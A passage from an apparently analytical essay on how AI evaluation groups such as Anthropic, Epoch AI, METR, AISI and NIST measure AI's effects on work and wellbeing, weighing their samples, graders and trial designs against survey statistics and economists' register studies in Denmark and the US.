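2. Clio turns each statement into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that statements with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then divides the statements into clusters. Clio drops any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
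3. A language model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and summary, again leaving out private details. A further check by a model removes clusters whose summaries still contain any.
4. Clio arranges the clusters, of which there may be thousands, under a few dozen broad headings.
5. Analysts browse the result as a map or a tree, and can colour it by another facet, such as language.

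Running the system on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, while a person spending one minute on each would need almost 1,700 hours. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it assigned 94% to the right topic. Accuracy may be lower in ordinary use, because real conversations change subject more than ones a model wrote to fit a topic. The privacy protections have no formal guarantee. Anthropic's own audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final clusters, and outside researchers have since tested the protections in *CLIOPATRA* (2026).

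The Anthropic Economic Index applies this kind of analysis to work. It matches conversations to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. Its 18,796 tasks are too many for one prompt, so the model chooses in stages. Stein, who borrowed Anthropic's method for AISI's tools, describes the model picking one of 12 broad groups, then one of the narrower groups inside it (400 in all), then a single task. A request to fix a broken web page might go first to IT systems, then to website maintenance, then to a task that O*NET lists under web developers. Researchers can then look up that occupation's wages or its share of employment.

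For the June 2026 edition, the latest, Anthropic (2026) replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling, which allows hourly figures. The share of personal conversations rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Because this increase was predictable, it is also a rough check on the classifier. A new classifier labels what each conversation produced, most often an explanation (17%) or a document or report (15%).

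The index classifies tasks, which don't reliably show the jobs of the people who ask for them. Anthropic surveyed a random sample of Claude users and linked about 9,700 replies to the respondents' own usage. Managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks were 4% of sessions, apparently because managers use Claude mostly for other things. Reading the 4% as the share of users who are managers could therefore underestimate that share by a factor of nearly six.

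Anthropic had a proper sampling frame for this survey, but it was a list of Claude users, so someone who lost a job to AI and then cancelled their Claude subscription would be unlikely to appear in the data. The linked sample also left out people with fewer than five sessions, and Anthropic warns of possible selection bias among those who answered. Only 12% of respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of American employment. Respondents who handed whole tasks to Claude most often were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security, but Anthropic says enthusiasts may simply delegate more. Controlling for how long people had used Claude barely changed the result, which is some evidence against that explanation, though Anthropic says it can't rule it out.

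Grading is also a problem. For its January edition, Anthropic (2026) added measures by having Claude answer set questions about transcripts, including how successful Claude had been. Given what AISI reports about how graders treat their own model families, that measure especially needs a check by people or another company's model.

### How many hours of work is a piece of code?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, used language models as judges on a question closer to economics, how much human effort AI-assisted code represents. Its data were 7,524 pull requests (packages of changes to a program) that developers had merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. Models from three companies read a description and a sample of each change and estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who knew the code would need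 to make it without AI. Epoch took the median of the three estimates, spread the hours evenly over the days on which someone had worked on the change, and added up each person's hours for each day.

For 41 core contributors, 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 had more than 24 hours of estimated work, up from 2% (only two days out of 101) a year earlier. The share was even lower in the last two quarters of 2025, so most of the rise came in 2026.

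Epoch calls these figures an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built something different. If an engineer has AI write a testing program that would have taken 30 hours by hand, but she would otherwise have managed without it, she has not saved 30 hours. Epoch also says the result is not causal evidence, because there is no comparison with engineers working without AI.

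The estimates are rough. The three models ranked the changes in almost the same order, but for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If every estimate were half the true figure, the share of days above 24 hours would be 25% instead of 8%. METR, which devised the original version of the method, found that its judges' estimates were within a factor of two or three of human estimates. Those judges read full transcripts of the agents' work, so Epoch does not claim the same accuracy. Epoch also calculated its error bars as if every working day were independent, although many of the days came from the same people. A survey statistician would group the days by engineer and would probably get wider bars.

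Running judges over a code repository is ordinary work for a model tester. Each of these projects could go further only with a design from outside model testing:

| Project | What carried over whole | Question still open | Design that could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein's collection of tools | Scraping, cleaning and classifying public code | What share of firms let AI agents make payments? | A random sample of firms from a business register |
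| Anthropic Economic Index | Clustering and labelling conversations in bulk | What share of workers use AI for each kind of task? | A random sample of workers, including people who never use Claude |
| Epoch AI's estimate | Language models as judges of code | How much more do engineers produce because of AI? | A trial that assigns tasks by lot, with or without AI |

### Statistics moving into model tests

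In the other direction, testers have adopted methods for handling uncertainty. In 2025, most evaluation reports still gave a score with no measure of uncertainty, according to Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) in *HiBayES*. The team, all at AISI, drew on statistical practice in the natural and social sciences to build software for hierarchical models. These models account for groups within groups in the data, such as repeated attempts at a question, questions within a topic, and topics within a field.

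Their main device is partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for a small group towards the average of all the groups. Suppose an agent attempts many types of task. Its success rate averages 50% across the types, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between them. On one type it has attempted only five tasks and solved four. A simplified version of the calculation is:

estimate = w × 80% + (1 − w) × 50%, where w = n ÷ (n + 25)

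Here n is the number of tasks attempted. The 25 is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result (about 0.25) divided by the variance between types (0.01). With five tasks, w is one sixth and the estimate is 55%. If the agent had solved 80 of 100 tasks, w would be 0.8 and the estimate 74%. HiBayES estimates all these quantities together and gives a range for each. The method suits agent tests because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. Pollsters can use the same calculation for a district where only five people answered.

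Luettgau and colleagues also show how a plain average can mislead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 47% of 1,257 coding questions right and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging over all the questions gives 78%, mostly because there were five times as many about reasoning. The hierarchical model in HiBayES treats the two fields alike, so it puts overall performance midway between them, at about 66%. That is more sensible as a default, but a survey statistician would still ask what mix of coding and reasoning the score is supposed to represent, since survey weights take the mix from a known population.

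*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST document, addresses the same question of what a score stands for. It separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns the questions on the test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns a wider population of similar questions. If a model always gets the same 60 of a test's 100 questions right and always fails the other 40, its benchmark accuracy is 60%, with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy is 60% give or take about 10 points, because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the document, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The wider interval assumes that the questions are like a random draw from the population. Testers have borrowed the formula for it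 from survey statisticians, but benchmark writers seldom have the sampling frame that would justify its use, a list of all possible questions to draw from.

The NIST team's statistical models also estimate a capability for each AI system and a difficulty for each question. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, rests on the same idea. In its simplest form:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

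When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and when ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. METR's time-horizon curve has a similar form but measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. NIST fitted its statistical models to 22 language models' answers on three benchmarks. On one of these, a set of hard science questions called GPQA-Diamond, a question's difficulty for the language models was only weakly related to the difficulty its writers had assigned. The writers may have misjudged the difficulty, or people and models may find different questions hard.

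*AI Cartography* (2026) uses another method from psychological testing, the generalizability study, to divide the variation in leaderboard scores among sources such as the model's architecture, the benchmark, the submitter, and how developers tuned the model.

All of these methods work on data that testers already have, so testers don't need to find people and persuade them to answer questions. This probably helps explain why the methods have moved so readily.

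### Turning effects on people into a model test

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) proposes model tests for effects on wellbeing. The researchers start from findings, such as that students who rely on AI without guidance may learn less, and derive behaviours that a judge can look for in a transcript. For example, guiding a student's reasoning counts as good, and completing the assignment without explanation counts as bad. The benchmark has 809 such metrics, on subjects from privacy to creativity. For each one, a language model writes scenarios, another plays a teenage or adult user for up to six turns, and a third judges whether the behaviour occurred.

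The ten models tested showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of conversations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. On learning and skills, they avoided the harmful behaviours only 16.3% of the time. The grading seems fairly sound, since the majority view of outside experts matched the judge's in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. But the experts assessed only what the models did in the conversations, and no person used the models in these tests.

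The simulated users were also instructed to provoke failures, for instance by pressing again for a direct answer after the model had declined. The project's reviewers rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they checked. The 53.1% figure therefore does not measure prevalence.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that evaluation must ultimately relate these behaviours to validated outcomes in people. For learning, that would mean showing that students do better with models that score well. Researchers could randomly assign classes to a high-scoring or low-scoring model, then test every student months later without AI. They would need to assign whole classes to limit interference between classmates, and to use several pairs of models because any two differ in many ways besides their scores. Slow-building harms would be harder to validate, because a student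 may take a year to lose the habit of working things out alone and ImpactBench's conversations end after six turns.

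## What happened when model testers ran studies of people?

METR, AISI and NIST have all collected data from people as well as from models. METR ran two randomised trials with software developers and then surveyed technical workers. AISI tested whether AI helps people in Britain with common work tasks, and separately studied persuasion and emotional reliance. NIST ran a pilot in which people used AI applications to plan meals and trips. All three found it harder to work out whom and what their results described than to run the tests.

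### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

By early 2025 models were doing well on programming benchmarks, but professional programmers work on large projects with long histories, and other people have to accept their code. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI helped with that kind of work. The researchers recruited 16 developers from METR's professional networks and the active contributors to popular open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

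Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. They did the work, usually while recording their screens, and submitted it for the project's normal review. Afterwards they reported how long the task had taken, including time spent on any changes the reviewer wanted. METR collected data on 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

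Defining the tasks before random assignment was a good decision because some earlier field studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done. Using real work also helped, since half of the 14 studies of programmers' productivity in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) were laboratory experiments.

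Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts for predictions. Economists expected a time saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%, so the economists predicted no better than the machine-learning experts. The researchers examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They warned that AI could still be useful in other settings, and that later models might speed up these same developers. Most of the developers had used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far out of date.

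METR defined its estimand as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

This is the effect of being allowed to use AI, since developers could choose not to use it. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reran METR's analysis on its public data and got the same 19% slowdown. That figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of time, which gives a typical proportional change per task, while the formula adds up hours and so gives long tasks more weight. Suppose AI doubles the time for a one-hour task and halves it for a ten-hour task. The typical proportional change is zero, but total time falls from 11 hours to 7. When Lijo compared total hours, the slowdown was 24%, which was larger mainly because times with AI were more spread out.

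With only 16 developers, the estimated uncertainty also depends on the statistical method. METR's 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% slower. Lijo used a method suited to small groups and got an interval from a very slight speedup to a 42% slowdown, so the evidence that AI slowed these developers down is borderline. The evidence that they misjudged its effect is stronger, because even the slight speedup at the bottom of that interval is far from the 20% time saving they thought they had made.

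Lijo also calculates that a trial of this size could reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% slowdown would take about 1,350 tasks and proportionally more developers. It is also impossible to tell from the data how often AI helped, because each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it. AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

### Developers who would not work without AI

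METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. METR (2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. The returning developers' estimate had changed from a slowdown in the first trial to a speedup of about the same size. A review, *Vibe Coding* (2026), describes it as "essentially unchanged", possibly because of the confusing sign in METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%".

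METR warned that these figures were an unreliable measure of how much AI was helping. By late 2025 many developers had become used to AI agents and did not want to work without them.

Developers who joined the trial had to do about half their tasks without AI. A growing share refused to join, and they were probably the ones who gained most from AI. In a hypothetical example, half of all developers save 10% of their time with AI and the other half save 50%, for an average of 30%. If half of the big savers refuse to join, the average among those who do join is about 23%. Randomisation can't correct this, because tasks are randomly assigned only after developers have joined and submitted them.

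Developers who did join could still hold back tasks, and between 30% and 50% of them told METR they had done so because they did not want to do those tasks without AI. One held back tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has two tasks like that and eight others that take two hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI. Using AI for everything would cut the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer submitted only the eight short tasks, even a perfectly run trial would measure a saving of 10%.

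METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. A developer who needed $80 an hour to make up for giving up AI half the time would have joined the early-2025 trial and refused the later one. METR thinks rising expectations of AI explain most of the extra refusals, but that the pay cut contributed. If so, the pay cut also made AI look less helpful than it was. Lower pay may also have put off developers who could earn more elsewhere, and it isn't clear whether they gain more or less from AI than other people. The two trials are also harder to compare because both the tools and the pay changed.

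Running several agents at once makes it hard to say how long a task took. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 50 minutes while it runs, then spends 15 minutes checking the result. The task took 25 minutes of her attention but 75 minutes by the clock. If she could have done it by hand in an hour, AI saved her 35 minutes by the first measure and added 15 by the second. Which figure developers write down can therefore bias the estimate in either direction.

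Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI would be too short, and AI would again look less helpful than it was. Others said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests they wrote, which a comparison of times doesn't measure.

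METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound on the true speedup. The missing developers and tasks make that a reasonable inference, but it is unclear which way the problem with recording time biased the estimate, and the intervals are wide enough that chance could matter a good deal. METR thinks, based partly on conversations with participants, that developers were gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before.

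In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) made a rough attempt to allow for the missing data. TFD found a 6% speedup across the whole public dataset, and 12% on tasks for which developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those with the largest speedups, which gave a speedup of about 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that favoured a large speedup, and says the method cannot truly correct for people and tasks that are not in the data. But the exercise suggests that correcting for selection on the scale METR describes could more than triple the estimate.

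METR has considered several other designs, each with a drawback. If it set the tasks itself, developers could not withhold any, but the work would be less realistic. If it assigned each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, they would have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to join, and the trial would have less power to detect an effect. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to comply. METR also listed observational data and questionnaires as options, and it has since published a survey.

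### Asking people how much AI helps

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It recruited them from among its own staff and their professional contacts, and through GitHub, academic directories and the social network X. This was a convenience sample, made up of people the researchers could easily reach. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts.

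A response rate that low allows a lot of selection bias. Suppose a third of technical workers are AI enthusiasts, and that 4% of enthusiasts answer the email but only 1% of everyone else does. The overall response rate would be 2%, and enthusiasts would make up two thirds of the replies. METR warns that its results plausibly have significant selection bias. It ran the survey mainly to learn how to track the speed-up of AI research, so it was not trying to represent workers in general.

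The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. METR expected a gap like this, for much the same reason that Epoch AI called its estimate of hours saved an upper bound. In an example adapted from METR's, someone spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work and four hours on a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand:

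speed = (36 + 120) ÷ 40 = 3.9 times

Nobody would have spent 120 hours on the website, so the value of the week's work may have risen only slightly. Separating speed from value improved on earlier surveys of AI users, and a survey methodologist would raise the same kind of question about construct validity.

The questions were also difficult to answer. Respondents estimated what fraction of the value of their work they could have produced without AI, and how long equally valuable work would have taken them without it. METR meant the two answers to be roughly reciprocal, but they were noticeably inconsistent. A survey methodologist would have wanted to interview people about how they reached their answers before finalizing the wording. Many respondents also complained that the survey was too long.

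Even with better wording, the survey could not show whether the answers were true. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. In the survey, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Their estimates may have been more accurate because they knew about the earlier mistake, but METR says they may also have overreacted to it, or may do different work. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

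METR wants to survey the same people again. The median respondent predicted that AI would multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027, and METR could compare that prediction with what people report then. This would be a useful check on their forecasts, but both figures would be self-reported and come from the same unrepresentative group.

### AISI's four tasks and the British workforce

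The AI Security Institute (AISI) came closer to studying a whole country. *AI and the future of work* (2026) describes its pilot trial "targeted at a representative sample of the UK workforce". AISI started from O*NET, the American catalogue of occupations that Anthropic uses to classify conversations. O*NET groups the general work activities that many jobs share into four categories. From each category, AISI picked the activity that appears in the most occupations and worked with outside experts to design a task that needed no specialist knowledge.

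AISI recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research. It randomly gave some of them access to a language model released in early 2025, while the others worked without AI. An automatic grader scored every answer, and AISI measured how long each person took and calculated their points per minute.

| Task | Score | Time | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
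| Monitoring processes or surroundings | +22% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Drafting and specifying equipment | +23% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Organising and prioritising work | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Interpreting information for others | Not significant | −42% | +102% |
| Average of the four | +25% | Not significant | +61% |

Points per minute are points divided by time, so the averages imply that people with AI took about 22% less time (1.25 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 0.78). The pilot was too small to distinguish a saving of that size from chance, so the lack of a significant difference does not mean that nothing changed.

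The same issue affects AISI's explanation of the results by task. AISI found no significant gain on organising work, and suggests that this is because AI is still weaker at open-ended tasks. But if the average gain in score is a weighted mean of the four tasks, organising work had the largest estimated gain. The average was 25%, and the other three tasks were all below it, with gains of 22% on monitoring, 23% on drafting and about 17% on interpreting information (implied by the figures for time and points per minute). The estimate for organising work may have been too noisy to be significant, especially since people and the automatic grader agreed less well on that task than on the others. An econometrician would have been wary of reading anything into the difference between tasks.

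Biased automatic grading is a particular risk here because only one group had a language model's help. AISI had people regrade a subset of answers from both groups and found strong agreement on three tasks. That is reassuring, but the automatic scores could agree strongly with the human ones and still slightly favour one group. The most useful check would compare the gap between automatic and human scores for answers written with AI and for answers written without it.

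Points per minute is a questionable measure of productivity, because it can give a hasty poor answer and a slow good one the same score. Lijo re-examines an experiment in which management consultants worked on a problem that researchers had chosen because AI handled it badly. Without AI, 84.5% of them got it right, in 37.7 minutes on average. With AI and some training in how to use it, 60% got it right, in 26.2 minutes. That is 2.24 correct answers per 100 minutes without AI and 2.29 with it, so by this measure AI made the consultants slightly more productive, even though more of them got the answer wrong. Besides points per minute, AISI reported quality and time separately, so readers can see whether a gain came from better work or from faster work.

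The largest step is from these four tasks to the British workforce. AISI notes that the four activities occur in all 412 of Britain's occupational groups, and suggests that AI could raise productivity for a significant number of workers. That an activity occurs in an occupation says little about how much time people spend on it. A rough calculation for one activity would be:

time saved in an occupation = share of working time spent on the activity × share of that time in which workers use AI × saving when they use it

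Suppose people in some occupation spend 10% of their working time interpreting information for others, use AI for half of that work, and save 42% of the time on that half, as in the pilot. They would save 10% × 50% × 42%, or 2.1%, of their working time. If they spent only 2% of their time on this activity, they would save about 0.4%.

The pilot estimates only the last term, using one artificial task for each activity. A nurse who explains test results and a solicitor who explains a contract are both interpreting information for others, but results from 500 people recruited online to do a task that needs no specialist knowledge may be a poor guide to either. Estimating the other two terms requires a survey of how people in each occupation spend their time and use AI.

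AISI concedes much of this. It says that it cannot be sure these isolated effects would produce substantial gains for whole occupations, that its small sample makes the results highly uncertain, and that readers should treat them as preliminary. It planned to test more activities and how well AI agents could do the tasks with little human help. Britain's future-of-work research has since moved to the AI Economics Institute (AIEI), a joint unit of the Treasury and the science department. Testing more activities would improve the pilot's estimates of the saving, but the working-time figures would still have to come from another source.

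### What NIST's ARIA pilot measured

*The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) describes NIST's plan to observe directly what happens when people use AI in simulated real-world conditions. The programme's designers left wider effects, such as those on the workforce, for possible later research. They also acknowledged that gathering the public's views requires specific expertise in collection and analysis.

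Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2025). The applications helped people learn about television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan trips. NIST chose these harmless subjects as proxies for serious ones. A plot spoiler stood in for private or dangerous information, and a meal that ignored someone's dietary needs stood in for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. The proxies made testing cheap and safe, but someone would still have to show that an application that withholds spoilers also protects medical records.

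NIST tested the applications in three ways, including model testing with scripted prompts and red-teaming. For the red-teaming, NIST worked with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, which opened enrolment to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. Open enrolment suits red-teaming because it brings in people with many different ideas about how to break an application, and they don't need to resemble the public.

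Field testing was meant to show ordinary use, and NIST had said it would involve a "large number of human interactions". NIST's instructions gave people a situation, such as wanting to plan a meal that fits their dietary needs, and let them talk to the application until they felt they had what they needed, after which they filled in a questionnaire. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for three of the applications, based partly on the responses of 19 field testers and 51 red-teamers.

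Nineteen people are too few to show how often an application gives ordinary users bad advice, no matter how NIST chose them. If it gave bad advice to one user in twenty, there would be a 38% chance that none of the 19 received any.

NIST converted the testers' answers and expert annotators' judgments to a scale from 0 to 10, with higher numbers for higher risk. It combined them within each type of test, mostly by averaging, and then took the highest of the three results as the application's overall score:

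| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The meal planner's overall score comes entirely from model testing, for which NIST lists eight prompts. Field testers were fairly happy with the planner, and their ratings came to only 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems the annotators noticed, or that the scripted prompts did not resemble the way people plan meals. Either way, thousands more satisfied field testers would not have lowered the overall score, because it is the highest result. Taking the highest result makes sense for spotting trouble, but it turns a study of ordinary use back into a search for the worst result, as in red-teaming. Greenberg and colleagues had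 no measure of uncertainty for the scores and sensibly declined to rank the applications.

NIST (2025) defines an impact in its glossary as a "real-world failure or opportunity that results from risks", but its pilot measured something much narrower. Field testers rated how helpful, accurate and complete the information was, and whether it broke the rules of the scenario. They also said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. This was the closest the pilot came to measuring an effect outside the chat window, but the published scores exclude those answers. The questionnaires covered only the session that had just ended, so nobody can tell from them whether a tester later cooked the meal or whether it made anyone ill.

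NIST's September 2026 planning manual outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation, but it is still about evaluating an AI application. A study of AI's effects on society would have to start with a population and follow what happens to it.

### What a survey statistician could have prevented

ARIA's problems were probably the easiest to avoid. NIST decided which questions counted as evidence for which concept only after testing had finished, though it plans to do this while designing the questions in future. A survey methodologist would have insisted on that from the start, and might have emailed the field testers a week later to ask what they had cooked. Greenberg and colleagues themselves suggest more coordination with questionnaire designers. But ARIA was a pilot, and pilots are meant to find such problems before a larger study.

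METR could also have avoided mixing up the effects of newer tools and lower pay by keeping the old rate of $150 an hour. For 800 tasks, that would have cost about $160,000 more if tasks averaged two hours, as in the early-2025 trial. A cheaper option would have been to randomly offer some developers $50 an hour and others $150, then compare how many joined, which would at least have shown how much pay affected participation.

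For the survey, a statistician could have drawn a random sample from a defined list, such as the active contributors to a set of GitHub projects, and then followed up with a small random group of those who ignored the first email. With enough calls and a larger payment, some would have answered, and METR could have compared them with those who replied straight away. METR could then have said whom its results represented and had some idea of the bias, though the sample would not have represented all technical workers.

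Withheld tasks are a harder problem to fix. METR could have chosen tasks at random from all the open ones on each project's public tracker, instead of letting developers decide what to submit. But about half the tasks in the early-2025 trial had never been on the public tracker, so this would have missed a lot of the work. Developers could also still have left a task undone if they disliked the result of the coin flip.

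Some of METR's work on these studies fits a model tester's training well. Testers spend much of their time looking for ways a good score could mislead, and METR examined its own trials the same way. It went through 20 possible explanations for the slowdown, surveyed participants about the tasks they were withholding, and told readers not to trust its later, more welcome result. It also published the data from both trials, which Lijo and TFD needed to check them. AISI's pilot is weaker evidence that testers' skills transfer, because AISI had help from the economics consultancy Frontier Economics, the Institute for the Future of Work and specialists in education.

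No statistician could have made developers give up tools they now depend on, and economists face the same problem. They can randomise whole firms instead of single tasks, but firms can refuse too, and managers who expect large gains from AI have the strongest reason to. They can also compare a new AI system with an older one, which more people would accept, but that measures only the benefit of an upgrade. If an AI service goes down for a day, economists can measure how much less its users get done. But those users have organised their work around AI and lose it suddenly, so they may cope much worse than people who never had it.

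Careful methods also take time, and AI tools change in the meantime. METR published its early-2025 trial in July 2025, and by February 2026 it believed that developers were getting more help from AI than the trial had found. The model in AISI's pilot was about a year old when the results came out. A better sample and more thorough follow-up would have made both studies more accurate, but the results would still have described AI systems that many people had already stopped using.

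## What does measuring a whole society require that a testing team lacks?

METR had almost no way to check what technical workers told it about AI's value to their work. Economists in Denmark asked workers similar questions and then looked up the respondents' monthly earnings in records that go back to 2008.

### Comparing Danish survey answers with pay records

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, studied 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including software developers, teachers and office clerks. They worked with Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, which can write to every Dane through a digital mailbox. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, they invited 115,000 workers to take a survey about AI chatbots. For each occupation, they chose workplaces at random and invited all the relevant workers there, so they could check colleagues'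 accounts of their employer's AI policy against each other.

In each round of Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, about 25,000 people gave complete answers, or 22% of those invited. The sample came from official registers, so they could check that respondents resembled the population in age, earnings and wealth. METR could say little about the people who ignored its emails. Humlum and Vestergaard also randomly varied the reward for taking part, to test whether people who responded only for a larger reward gave different answers. A difference would have suggested that people who never responded differed too, but the results held up.

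Humlum and Vestergaard could check whether workers who reported gains from chatbots had also had a rise in pay. Statistics Denmark could match every survey respondent, through a disguised version of their identity number, to the tax authorities' records of earnings, hours and occupation. The survey alone would have suggested large gains. Where employers encouraged chatbots, bought a company version and provided training, 93% of workers had used one at work and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day.

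At first sight they had. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar non-users whose employers did not encourage it, and those who used them without encouragement earned about 4% more. To find out whether chatbots had caused this, the researchers used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups have changed instead of where they ended up:

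effect = change among adopters − change among non-adopters

In an invented example, adopters earned 43,600 kroner a month in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and non-adopters earned 40,000. The adopters were therefore earning 9% more before they had a chatbot. Two years later, the figures were 45,780 and 42,000. Pay had risen by 5% in both groups, so the estimated effect of chatbots is 5% − 5% = 0. An economist who had only the later figures would see the 9% premium and might credit chatbots with it.

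Humlum and Vestergaard found much the same in the real records. The premiums predated chatbots, and the estimated effects on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero. The confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 2%; an earlier version of the paper had ruled out effects above 1%, according to FlowingData (2025). Even people who used chatbots every day or reported saving more than an hour a day had no detectable rise in pay.

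The method assumes that without chatbots, pay would have grown equally fast in both groups. Nobody can observe that, but economists can check whether pay grew equally fast in earlier years. Adopters' pay was already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT, so the main estimates subtract that earlier trend. If the trend would have faded without chatbots, but they kept it going, subtracting it would hide a real effect.

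Difference-in-differences also misses any effect shared by both groups. If chatbots lowered the pay of every accountant in Denmark by 3%, adopters and non-adopters alike, the method would show no effect. Economists call this the missing intercept, and it is a form of the interference in the earlier example of the job applicants. Humlum and Vestergaard reply that the 11 occupations kept a steady 20% share of the country's hours and earnings, and that 99.5% of non-adopters said chatbots had not affected their pay. The steady share is useful evidence against a large effect, but the non-adopters' answers are weaker evidence because an accountant can't easily know what she would have earned if chatbots didn't exist.

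The results also don't show that chatbots had no effect on productivity. A teacher who prepares lessons in half the time may have the same salary and recorded hours as before. The registers did show that by the end of 2024 adopters had moved into new occupations more often than non-adopters, and that those who moved had faster pay growth than other Danish workers. But chatbots may be especially attractive to people who have just changed jobs, so this doesn't show that chatbots caused the moves.

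### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. They estimated each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do or speed up, and divided the occupations into fifths by exposure.

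Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. To express the gap as a shortfall, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask how many young people would have jobs in the exposed occupations if employment there had also grown by 10%:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, and there was no sign that they dismissed more. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread job losses across the economy.

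Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as facts about employment, not as estimates of what AI caused. When they tested rival explanations, the gap remained after they left out technology firms and computer occupations, and after they allowed for remote work and each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. But when they allowed for education, the fall in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed, shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. In their other sample, the adjusted fall was 6 points, which chance could explain.

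It isn't clear which figure is better, and more payroll records of the same kind wouldn't settle it. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so something else that hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, could explain part of the fall. In that case, adjusting for education is right. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes some of AI's own effect.

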